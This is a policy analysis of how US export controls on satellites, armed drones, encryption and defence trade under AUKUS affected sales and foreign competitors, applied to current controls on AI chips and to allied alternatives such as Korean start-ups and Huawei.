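Both sides of the debate support Hoffner's account of Europe's motives. *Tilting at windmills* (Burris 2010) lists changes in the market, a wish for independence from the United States, and "pride and profit" among the reasons space industries grew elsewhere. Europe built Galileo from a similar mix of motives. American controls could strengthen the wish for independence, but they did not create it.

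### How much higher the share might have been

Hoffner accepts that the American share might have risen further without ITAR. The recovery shows only that other forces were stronger than the controls in those years. To measure the sales lost to the controls, one would need to know how many satellites American companies would have sold under Commerce rules.

The US share of geostationary satellites gives a rough upper limit on the sales lost to the controls in the early years, because it excludes the telephone networks and most government purchases. That share fell by ten percentage points. If the world launched 20 such satellites a year and the controls caused the whole decline, US manufacturers lost two satellites a year to them.

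Chinese orders probably made up a large part of American losses. The Space Review counts more than six satellites that Chinese operators ordered from European and Israeli companies between 1999 and early 2006. It estimates total American losses over that period at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, including $1.5 billion to $3 billion from Chinese orders. Loosening the rules only for allies would not have brought those orders back.

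That leaves perhaps one large satellite a year for the rest of the world, though each could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Some known cases are consistent with this estimate. Telesat Canada, tired of ITAR paperwork, ordered a satellite from the European company Astrium. Arabsat, an operator owned by Arab states, chose Astrium over Lockheed Martin for two satellites in 2003, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. Satellite executives also told The Space Review that American companies had declined to bid for three to six contracts outside China.

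The controls may also have affected new products. American manufacturers introduced no new basic satellite design between 1999 and 2006, while European manufacturers introduced three. But European governments, unlike the US government, invested directly in commercial satellite makers, so export rules are only one possible cause.

### After 2014

The 2014 change eased satellite sales to allies but kept the embargo on China, so it should be a good test of the effects of looser export controls. Forecast International expected it to help American manufacturers but thought the effect would be hard to measure.

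In October 2024 BIS loosened the rules again, dropping its licence requirement for certain spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, including some that observe the Earth or service other satellites. It also dropped the requirement for many less sensitive parts going to more than 40 allies and partner states. Large satellites usually take two or three years from contract to launch, so revenue from sales under these rules is only now starting to appear.

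A simple comparison of satellite market shares before and after 2014 would mostly measure the rise of SpaceX. The company began launching its Starlink internet satellites in large numbers in 2019 and now operates thousands of them. It builds them for its own network, so they raise the American share of satellite production without a foreign customer choosing an American manufacturer. Starlink also competes with the operators that buy large geostationary satellites, and orders for those have fallen. In 2025 Airbus, Thales and Leonardo, three of Europe's main space companies, agreed to combine their satellite businesses.

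SpaceX's rockets are a useful comparison because rockets stayed on the Munitions List in 2014. The American share of the international commercial launch market had fallen from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006, a drop the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes mainly to price. SpaceX then won many foreign customers with low prices, even though ITAR still applied. One was Turkmenistan, whose Thales-built satellite flew on a SpaceX rocket in 2015 instead of a Chinese one. A much cheaper product can evidently win foreign customers despite strict controls, although SpaceX might have sold more launches without them.

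SpaceX's growth makes overall market share useless for judging the 2014 change. Researchers could instead leave out Starlink, count how often American companies won open competitions for geostationary satellites, and compare countries that qualify for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception with countries that do not. In the 2014 survey, 13 of the 20 main foreign markets for American space products qualified. But with so few orders each year, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

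### Comparing satellites with AI chips

The satellite makers' losses are weak evidence about the effects of current chip export rules for allies, which are much lighter. In 2005 an American manufacturer waited about 85 days for permission to discuss a satellite's technical details with a German customer, whereas in 2026 a company in Frankfurt can order a server of Nvidia chips without a licence. The losses are more relevant to proposals for new licence requirements, such as the Commerce Department's February 2026 draft, since withdrawn.

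| | Satellites after 1999 | AI accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a close ally | State Department approval, often with a separate agreement for technical talks | Usually no licence |
| Foreign suppliers | Established European manufacturers | No allied manufacturer of comparable strength |
| Foreign product without American parts | Largely free of American rules | Still under the EAR if a factory used American equipment |
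| Product | A few dozen large satellites a year, each adapted to its customer | Standard chips in very large numbers |
| Main customers of American makers | The US government, with over half of domestic sales | Private companies |

Delay is the problem with satellite controls most likely to recur with chips. Satellite buyers went elsewhere even though the State Department approved nearly every application, because they could not be sure when approval would come. A new licence requirement for allied chip buyers could also drive them away, particularly if the current chip shortage ends and rival suppliers have stock to sell. The cost of the paperwork would again be hardest on small American companies.

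Limits on what buyers may do with a product could also lead them to choose another supplier. Alcatel's customers wanted to launch their satellites from China, and a data-centre operator may want to resell its chips or rent them to any customer. In both cases the buyer objects to the wait before the sale and to American control after it.

The biggest difference between satellites and chips is that a dissatisfied satellite buyer could switch to a foreign supplier. Telesat could turn to Astrium, which already made satellites of similar quality. Under the foreign direct product rule, a German company has almost no way to buy accelerators that American rules don't cover. Thales could not escape ITAR even though it only had to remove controlled parts, which is easier than replacing the American equipment in a chip factory.

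However, a chip customer who did leave might be harder to win back than a satellite customer. Satellite operators can run American and European satellites side by side, and Intelsat chose the European company Astrium in 2000 but bought from the American company Loral in 2004. A company that rewrites its software for another maker's accelerators has a reason to keep buying them. Strict chip controls would therefore probably drive away fewer allied customers at first than ITAR did, but each loss could last longer.

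## What tighter and looser munitions controls did to sales and production

Satellite buyers who disliked American rules could turn to European manufacturers that already made good satellites. At first, countries that wanted armed drones had very few suppliers. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had such drones before 2011, according to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought from China. The United States exported armed drones to only one country in those years.

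### A missile agreement that also covers drones

The United States restricted drone exports partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement that began in 1987 and has 35 members. It aims to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it covers drones because they too can carry a warhead to a distant target.

Category I, the most restricted group under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), contains missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting them (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Category II includes drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load, according to the Congressional Research Service. Governments can approve these exports more freely. The regime is voluntary, so each member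 decides how to apply it.

The payload limit mattered most to American companies, because they made the largest drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms. Chinese and Turkish manufacturers make smaller models that fall into the less restricted category, FlightGlobal reports. China never joined the regime, although it promised in 1992 to follow its guidelines. The newer Chinese CH-5 can carry 1,200 kilograms, more than twice the Category I limit.

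### Customers who went to China

By 2017 the United States had sold armed drones, or drones the buyer could arm, only to France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In 2013 the United Arab Emirates bought a version of the American Predator that could not carry weapons. It then bought armed Wing Loong drones from China. Jordan asked for American drones for years without success, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, and in 2018 it displayed its new Chinese ones.

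CSIS counted drone exports from 2008 to 2018 using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) database of arms transfers. The United States exported 292 drones, more than any other country, but only 35 were Predators or Reapers. China exported 181, and 163 of them were from the two families it sells for air strikes.

*The Sky's the Limit* (Madhavan, 2025) uses the same database to list orders of Chinese armed drones by buyer. The approximate figures total 415 drones. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all described as American security partners in The Economist's *Predator pricing*, ordered 203 of them. Pakistan, which is much closer to China, ordered 103.

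| Buyer | Armed drones ordered from China | Dealings with the United States | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 85 | Asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in 2025 | Bought Turkish drones and agreed to help produce them |
| United Arab Emirates | 50 | Received only unarmed Predators | Bought at least 22 Turkish drones |
| Iraq | 20 | Did not complete a Predator purchase | Bought a newer Chinese model |
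| Jordan | 6 | Asked repeatedly and was turned down | Put its Chinese drones up for sale |

### Whether refusals or prices drove buyers away

In a 2018 report, the research organisation RAND blamed American limits for a gap in the market that competitors filled, according to Defense News' *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018). CSIS agrees that the limits helped China but thinks the biggest attraction of Chinese drones may have been their price. It estimates that a CH-4 or Wing Loong II cost $1 million to $2 million, against $4 million for an American Predator, and a CH-5 cost $8 million, against $16 million for an American Reaper.

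Price is a weak explanation for the Emirates' purchases of Chinese drones. It could afford American drones, bought the unarmed version first and was still pressing for MQ-9s in 2026. RUSI, a London defence think tank, found that Middle Eastern buyers considered American drones better but bought Chinese ones to get round American restrictions, and also because they were cheaper and arrived sooner. Jordan reportedly disliked its Chinese drones enough to try to sell them, which suggests it would have preferred the American ones it had asked for.

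Iraq is harder to classify. CSIS says Iraq chose the CH-4 over a more expensive Predator, while South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market* says the country bought Chinese drones after failing to complete a Predator deal. The deal could have failed because of the price. By 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had reportedly left Iraq with only one working CH-4, yet it went back to China for the CH-5.

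Several NATO members bought cheap Turkish drones even though they could expect better treatment from Washington than Jordan received. Poland ordered 24 Bayraktar TB2s in 2021, then leased Reapers and ordered their successor, the MQ-9B SkyGuardian, so it evidently wanted both a cheap drone and a more capable one. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or $16 million each. Canada's contract for 11 SkyGuardians, with ground stations and initial weapons, cost $1.8 billion, or $164 million each. The packages differ, but looser rules alone would not close a price gap that large. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and its successors, told the Australian defence magazine ADBR that it "does not compete on price".

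Some buyers also prefer to have several suppliers. RUSI's *Foreign Military Sales in the Era of Great Power Competition* notes that Iraq operates American tanks alongside Soviet-designed ones, and that Gulf states consider their own industries and their relations with other powers when buying arms. The Gulf states might have bought some Chinese drones even if Washington had approved every request.

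If the five partners would have bought one Reaper for each of their 203 Chinese drones, American companies lost roughly $3.2 billion in aircraft sales. If the partners instead had a fixed budget and paid $2 million for each Chinese drone, the same money would have bought only about 25 Reapers, and the lost sales come to roughly $400 million. Both estimates assume that every Chinese sale resulted from an American refusal, and they leave out weapons, training and spare parts.

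Turkey's drone industry may have been the more lasting consequence. Turkey, a NATO ally, began developing its own drones after it could not import American ones, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. It might have built an industry anyway, but the refusals gave it an urgent reason. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) reports that nine of the eleven countries that first acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. Of the next eleven, three got them from China and six from Turkey.

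### What happened after the United States eased its rules

President Trump relaxed drone export policy in April 2018, with little visible effect on sales. In July 2020 the United States relaxed it further by deciding to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as Category II. The government could then approve their export without overcoming the strong presumption of denial.

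The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) gives an early measure of the results. Between 2018 and September 2023, China, Turkey and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%, or five or six sales. These figures count deals, so one large American contract counts the same as the sale of two TB2s to a small country. They also include two years before the 2020 change.

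The Emirates seemed likely to be the first Gulf customer to return. In November 2020 Washington cleared a possible sale of 18 MQ-9Bs in a package with F-35 fighter jets. President Biden paused the sale on taking office, and the F-35 deal later collapsed. The Emirates had still not placed a firm order for the drones when FlightGlobal published *GA-ASI, Calidus sign UAE co-production pact for MQ-9B, Gambit* in January 2026. By then it had received 20 TB2s and at least two larger Akinci drones from Turkey.

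In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. But Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, updated in November 2026, lists no American armed drones in Saudi or Emirati service. Fourteen months is a short time for a large arms purchase, so Saudi Arabia may still buy the MQ-9s.

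American drone sales to close allies have grown. Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI* puts signed deals for the MQ-9B at $12 billion. Canada, Poland, India and Denmark all signed before the latest rule change in September 2025, so that change did not cause their orders. The 2020 change may have helped with India, which had wanted armed American drones for years. In Europe, Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave governments a reason to buy more weapons of every kind. Most of the MQ-9B's buyers were also NATO allies, which Washington had always been most willing to supply.

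The timing also makes it doubtful that an earlier easing would have stopped Turkey's drone exports from growing. Turkey had only a few foreign customers in July 2020. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey. The United States had loosened its rules before most of those sales, but it did not offer a drone at a similar price and was unlikely to approve armed drones for military governments such as those of Mali and Burkina Faso.

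In August 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) further eased controls on the drones it regulates. It raised the flight time at which its national-security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). No sales figures exist yet for that change.

The tight rules did not lead General Atomics to move its factories abroad, but they allowed competitors to offer local production, which customers now expect. Saudi Arabia agreed with China in 2017 to build a drone factory and later arranged to produce Akinci drones with Turkey's Baykar. General Atomics has since signed a memorandum to explore building MQ-9Bs in the Emirates and an agreement to produce another drone with South Korea's Hanwha. If these plans go ahead, easier exports will move some production out of the United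 States, because winning customers depends partly on sharing the work with them.

### Licence exemptions for Canada

The drone rules determined whether a partner could buy at all. The closest allies could usually get American arms and complained mainly about paperwork.

Canada has long had the broadest exemption from ITAR because its defence industry has been closely linked to that of the United States since the Second World War. An American company can send certain unclassified military items to Canadian governments and registered Canadian companies without a licence, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* explains.

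In April 1999 the State Department sharply reduced the list of items that could be exported to Canada without a licence. American investigators had found cases of people using this exemption to send military goods through Canada to prohibited destinations such as Iran. Because exporters did not have to apply for a licence, officials could not check the buyer before the goods left. American officials also thought Canadian law gave them too little control over what happened to the goods afterwards.

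Canada responded by tightening its own rules, creating a programme that registers companies handling sensitive military goods and checks their employees. The State Department restored much of the exemption in 2001 but still required licences for some items. Washington had used the loss of easy access to persuade Canada to change its law, and it succeeded partly because Canada had few other ways to stay in American supply chains.

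The narrower exemption caused problems for Canadian companies, which complained of delays and of having to keep some foreign-born employees away from American technology. At about the same time, a Canadian company moved its order for the main structure of a radar satellite from an American supplier to an Italian one after problems with American export approval. That case is poor evidence of the exemption's effect, because Congress tightened the rules for satellites in the same year. There is no official figure for the sales that American or Canadian companies lost specifically because of the narrower exemption.

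### The AUKUS exemption

Australia and the United Kingdom wanted similar treatment. Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 exempted some sales within approved groups of companies. The treaties now cover fewer items than at first because many items have moved to the Commerce Department's control.

In 2021 the three countries formed AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together. Congress then ordered a broader exemption, which the US State Department (2024) put into effect on 1 September 2024. It has three main conditions:

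- **People:** Both sides must be authorised users. American companies qualify through their ordinary registration with the State Department, while British and Australian companies must enrol and pass a government review.
- **Place:** The transfer must take place within the three countries.
- **Technology:** The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List, which contains the most sensitive equipment and know-how.

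The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the rule, reports that more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users. Officials compared three months of licence requests for the two countries with the excluded list and found that about 18% would not qualify for the exemption. The department handled those requests in 16.6 days on average.

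Companies could avoid at most the remaining 82% of licences, because the exemption also requires both sides of a transfer to be enrolled. If 70% of the otherwise eligible requests involved only authorised users, the exemption would remove 57 of every 100 requests. The 18% is also a share of requests, so a licence for a few drawings counts as much as one for a whole weapon system. For trade in the other direction, the Australian government said in 2024 that its matching exemption would remove about 900 permits a year, for exports worth around A$5 billion.

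Users still complained about several parts of the system:

- **Enrolment:** One commenter called the process burdensome, slow and inconsistent among the three countries. The department replied that it had already simplified it.
- **Three lists:** Each country has its own list of excluded technology, and companies wanted the lists to match. The department said they could not match perfectly because the underlying export laws differ.
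- **Submarines:** One commenter objected that excluding technical data on submersible vessels would disrupt AUKUS itself. The department kept the exclusion to protect critical technology.
- **Re-exports:** A British company that receives an item under the exemption still needs American authorisation to send it to, say, Canada or Germany. The department rejected a proposal for a general licence covering NATO and other close partners.

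The department did accept part of one complaint, which was that the original exemption applied only within the three countries, even when their forces were serving elsewhere. The final rule adds a separate exemption for certain transfers that support those forces.

These changes affect only part of the arms trade. A State Department official told Congress in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defence trade between the United States and Australia goes through government-to-government sales. The department told the Congressional Research Service (2026) that it was not changing that process for Australia or the United Kingdom. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters promising to make the most of the exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). This is some evidence that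 companies were not already using the exemptions wherever they could.

Nobody has yet shown that the AUKUS exemption increased sales. A fair test would compare commercial arms sales to Australia and the United Kingdom with sales to similar allies, such as Japan, before and after September 2024. Companies that use the exemption don't have to apply for a license, but this may save them little time when officials handle even sensitive requests in less than three weeks. American satellite makers once waited months for permission to hold technical talks, so faster licensing, even without an exemption, can remove much of the delay that drove their customers away.

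### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption products as munitions. Armies and diplomats had long been the main users of strong codes, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading the foreign communications it intercepted. By the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary internet users needed encryption too.

American companies usually needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval for mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each additional bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, used about 250 computers to test roughly 100 billion keys an hour and broke a 40-bit code in three and a half hours. At that speed, trying every possible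 key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 4 × 10²³ years |

Faster computers soon made 56-bit keys inadequate too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a computer that found one in under three days.

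Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit encryption in North America and one with 40-bit encryption in most of the rest of the world. Foreign customers could therefore see that they were getting weaker security than Americans.

Opponents of the controls counted foreign encryption products to show that the rules no longer kept strong encryption from anyone. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, listed 656 by December 1997. In June 1999, a team led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University raised the total to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. British companies made the most, followed by German ones.

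The surveys showed that a determined buyer could find strong encryption abroad, but they did not measure lost sales, because a program with ten users counted as much as one with ten million. The Commerce Department and the NSA studied the market and concluded in a report released in 1996 that the controls had probably done little to reduce American companies' share of general-purpose software sales. They thought the controls had hurt makers of specialised security products more.

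Estimates of the cost varied widely. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, suggested as a cautious minimum that companies were already losing a few hundred million dollars in sales a year. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, tried to predict how a fast-growing internet economy would suffer. It predicted losses to the American economy of $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year.

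### From the Munitions List to nearly free export

President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list at the end of 1996, but exports of strong encryption remained restricted. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let officials obtain a spare key. Most foreign customers had little interest in buying products whose keys the American government might obtain.

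The main easing came in January 2000, when the government let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to private buyers in nearly every country after one technical review. That October, it gave allies a modest advantage by letting companies ship most products to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia, without waiting for the review to finish.

American products such as Microsoft's browser and operating system remained dominant, and Microsoft could now include strong encryption for customers everywhere. Customers had chosen these products mainly for reasons other than encryption, and foreign companies had often sold encryption to add to them rather than replace them. The German company Brokat, for example, sold banks software that strengthened the security of American browsers.

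Specialised security software is a more mixed case. Israel's Check Point became a leading maker of firewalls, and programmers in Australia wrote the free encryption software that later became OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers came to use. Export controls led the American company RSA Data Security to do development work abroad. In 1999 it hired the Australian programmers to staff a subsidiary in Brisbane so that it could sell strong encryption without American export approval. But Ireland's Baltimore Technologies, one of the best-known foreign competitors, collapsed within a few years of the 2000 easing. The end of the dot-com boom hurt it badly, so its failure does not prove that American companies won the customers back.

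In 2016 the security expert Bruce Schneier and two colleagues counted 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Foreign developers had not disappeared, but many of these products were small or free, and American companies still made most of the world's most widely used phones, browsers and messaging services. No consistent series of market shares covers the years before and after 2000, so it is unknown how much business, if any, was lost or regained.

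### What security agencies lost

In the first decade after the 2000 change, American police lost less than officials had feared. Soon after the change, courts began reporting how often criminal wiretaps encountered encryption. They reported no cases in which it prevented investigators from reading or hearing the intercepted messages until 2012, when they reported four. These figures cover domestic criminal investigations and exclude locked devices and wiretaps that investigators never attempted because they expected them to fail.

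The effect on foreign intelligence is much harder to judge. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme to make commercial products easier to exploit. The agency had therefore found other ways to read some communications, but it had to pay for access that weak exported products had once made easier. It could also have lost sources that remain secret.

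Weak encryption also created security risks. Many web servers still supported the old export versions long after the government stopped requiring them in 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using these versions, which put Americans at risk from encryption that companies had weakened for foreign customers. One of these attacks, called Logjam, initially worked against about 8% of the million most popular websites that used secure connections.

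### Does it matter when controls are loosened?

The cases partly support the common argument that Washington should loosen controls before foreign competitors become established, because customers who have left rarely return.

| Easing | Foreign competitors at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 2000 | Hundreds of products, but no replacement for the main American software | American companies kept most ordinary users, while foreign developers remained active |
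| Armed drones, 2020 and 2025 | China was established and Turkey was growing fast | Allies bought more, but Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had received no armed American drones by November 2026 |
| AUKUS exemption, 2024 | Some, but both allies already relied heavily on American arms | Fewer licences, with no measured change in sales |

The easing of encryption controls came closest to being both early and successful. Foreign products existed, but none had displaced the software that customers wanted most. The United Arab Emirates had bought Chinese drones for years before Washington cleared armed American models for it in 2020, and Saudi Arabia had bought from both China and Turkey before the 2025 easing. Both still wanted American drones, so the market remained open, but the years of refusal had given them other suppliers and a stronger position from which to ask for local production. The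 2014 easing for satellites also came after rivals were established, but its effect is hard to separate from SpaceX's growth.

The timing of looser controls matters less if the refused buyer could never have afforded the American product. Earlier approval might have won some of the Emirates' orders, but probably not Togo's, which went to a much cheaper Turkish drone. Loosening controls also helps little if the buyer was already getting nearly everything it asked for, as the AUKUS countries were.

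The United Arab Emirates waited from at least 2013 until 2020 for the United States to approve the sale of an armed drone, and bought Chinese ones in the meantime. It faced licence requirements for advanced AI chips only from October 2023, and gained better treatment in July 2026. A shorter period of restriction gives rivals less time to win customers, unless they already have a good enough product to sell.

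These cases cannot show how often controls create competitors, because controls that caused no trouble attract little attention. Governments also tend to loosen rules when foreign products have already made them ineffective. In 1999, for instance, supporters of easier encryption exports cited the survey of 805 foreign products. When governments loosen controls late, strong competitors will therefore often already exist, even if the delay did not create them.

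The results are also hard to compare because SIPRI counts drones, the State Department counts licence requests and the encryption surveys counted product names. None of these counts shows what buyers would have done under different rules.

The F-22 fighter jet, a less familiar case, shows how the choice of examples can change conclusions about the effects of munitions controls. Congress has barred its export since the late 1990s, even to allies. Japan wanted the F-22, but in 2011 it chose another American fighter, the F-35, and for more than a decade the ban seemed to have cost the United States very little. Then in 2022 Japan agreed to develop a new fighter with Britain and Italy.

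## Whether buyers can replace American AI chips

American AI chips would be much harder to replace than American armed drones. A government that could not buy armed drones from the United States could order them from China, and later from Turkey. A data-centre operator in Frankfurt can buy American accelerators today, but if the United States stopped allowing this, nearly every alternative would come either from China or from a factory that depends on American equipment.

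The simplest replacement for a top American chip might be a weaker American one. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's best chip was 23.6 times as fast as the best one that export rules let restricted countries buy, until an easing of the rules cut the gap to 3.54 times. An ally's loss from being refused the top chips would depend partly on where Washington set the performance limit.

### From chip design to software

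An ally that wanted to avoid American chips altogether would need a substitute, or continued access, at each of five layers.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | Other possible suppliers to an ally | Do American rules reach the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States) | Start-ups in South Korea, Japan and Europe; Huawei (China) | Yes, if American software or equipment helped to produce the chip |
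| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung (South Korea); later perhaps Rapidus (Japan) | Yes, through American equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (United States) | Yes, but sales between close allies need no licence |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Nobody, for the most advanced chips | Yes, but sales between close allies need no licence |
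| Software | Nvidia's CUDA | AMD's and Huawei's platforms; open frameworks such as PyTorch | Mostly not, if the code is public |

Many companies can design an accelerator, but most use design software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, or from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in Oregon. They also need a manufacturer, and TSMC and Samsung both use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The foreign direct product rule therefore covers even a Korean design made by Samsung. Both manufacturers would have good reason to comply with a ban, since they depend on American toolmakers for spare parts and on American companies for much of their business.

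Allies are much stronger in memory and lithography. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, but it makes their light sources in San Diego. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that since December 2024 American rules have covered foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip, and that BIS presumes all foreign chipmaking machines contain one. For now the restrictions apply to sales to China and to certain listed factories, so ASML can still sell to a Japanese factory. Washington could extend them to other countries by changing the list of destinations.

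Software would be the hardest layer for Washington to cut off, because the EAR generally doesn't cover published open-source code. A German company would still have PyTorch if its chip orders were blocked. But the code would also have to run well on a different chip, and how difficult that is depends on the task. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips but use more Chinese ones to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. A hospital that only runs finished models could probably switch sooner than a laboratory that trains new ones.

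### Accelerators from South Korea, Japan and Europe

South Korea has the most promising allied chip designers. In 2025, Rebellions announced a chip with a stated speed of about 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Samsung manufactures it and supplies the memory. FuriosaAI's main chip reaches about half a petaflop, and LG chose it in 2025 to run its models. Both chips are mainly for running models, not training them.

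A Korean government project shows how far these companies still are from replacing American chips. The telecoms company SK Telecom led a group, including the chip designer Rebellions, that trained a large national model, A.X K1, to reduce reliance on foreign models. But SK Telecom trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

Japan's Preferred Networks designs AI processors and has used them in its own supercomputers. The Japanese government is also paying for much of Rapidus, a new manufacturer that aims to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. Rapidus could make Japan less dependent on Taiwan, but it would not free Japan from American rules, because its manufacturing process builds on IBM technology.

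The British company Graphcore, once Europe's strongest candidate, designed accelerators for both training and running models. It struggled to win customers from Nvidia, and Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2024. The Dutch company Axelera sells chips mostly for devices such as cameras and factory equipment, and France's SiPearl designs general-purpose processors that work alongside accelerators. Europe bought about 24,000 Nvidia processors for its fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany.

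None of these companies sells anything close to Nvidia's volumes. They could supply some of the chips an ally needs to run models of moderate size, if Washington let their factories ship them. An ally that wants to train the largest models has no good source of chips outside the United States and China.

### The rule on foreign chip designers

Washington can also stop a foreign chip designer from becoming an alternative. Since January 2025, chip factories have had to presume that any advanced logic chip they make is a controlled data-centre chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the rule would help factories comply with export controls. A few months before the rule, TSMC had discovered that chips it made for another Chinese company had ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

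A factory could overcome the presumption in three ways, which ArentFox Schiff and JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describe:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and attests that it has few enough transistors.
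- An approved packaging company checks the number of transistors.

BIS approves designers individually if it considers the risk of diversion low. "Authorized" status requires less but is open only to designers based in Taiwan or the A:1 and A:5 countries.

The November 2026 rule made this status much more important. National Law Review reports that designers in countries BIS considers higher-risk can no longer use the two routes that relied on counting transistors. The rule also requires a licence to ship certain powerful chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

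Suppose a Korean start-up and an Israeli one each have TSMC make a powerful accelerator for the same customer in Frankfurt. TSMC can ship the Korean company's chips without a licence because South Korea is in both favoured groups. It needs a licence to ship the Israeli company's chips unless BIS has approved that company, even though Israel is a close American partner. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers without that approval. A designer in Singapore or Brazil would face the same requirement.

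Under a rule from April 2026, designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). The review gives BIS a way to catch companies that secretly order chips for Chinese customers, and a say over which foreign companies can compete with Nvidia. An Israeli engineer who wants to start an accelerator company now has a reason to put its headquarters in California, which would bring some know-how to the United States.

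### What Huawei can make

Huawei is the main supplier that doesn't need the US government's permission to manufacture. The table uses figures from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The outlet's 8-bit speeds for the H200 and B300 appear to include the sparsity shortcut, so the table lists half those values.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
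|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 5 | 279 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 144 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 (planned) | 7.2 | 384 | 38.4 |

Huawei's chip for early 2027 only matches the raw speed of one that Nvidia released in 2023. Tom's Hardware puts it at half the H200's speed, but that comparison probably counts a speed-boosting shortcut for Nvidia and not for Huawei. The memory figures are closer, which helps Huawei on tasks limited by memory.

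Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking very large numbers of them. This takes much more electricity, so Tom's Hardware expects the systems to be unattractive wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD. An ally refused advanced American chips would have to choose between Huawei's chips, weaker American ones, those from small allied suppliers, and going without.

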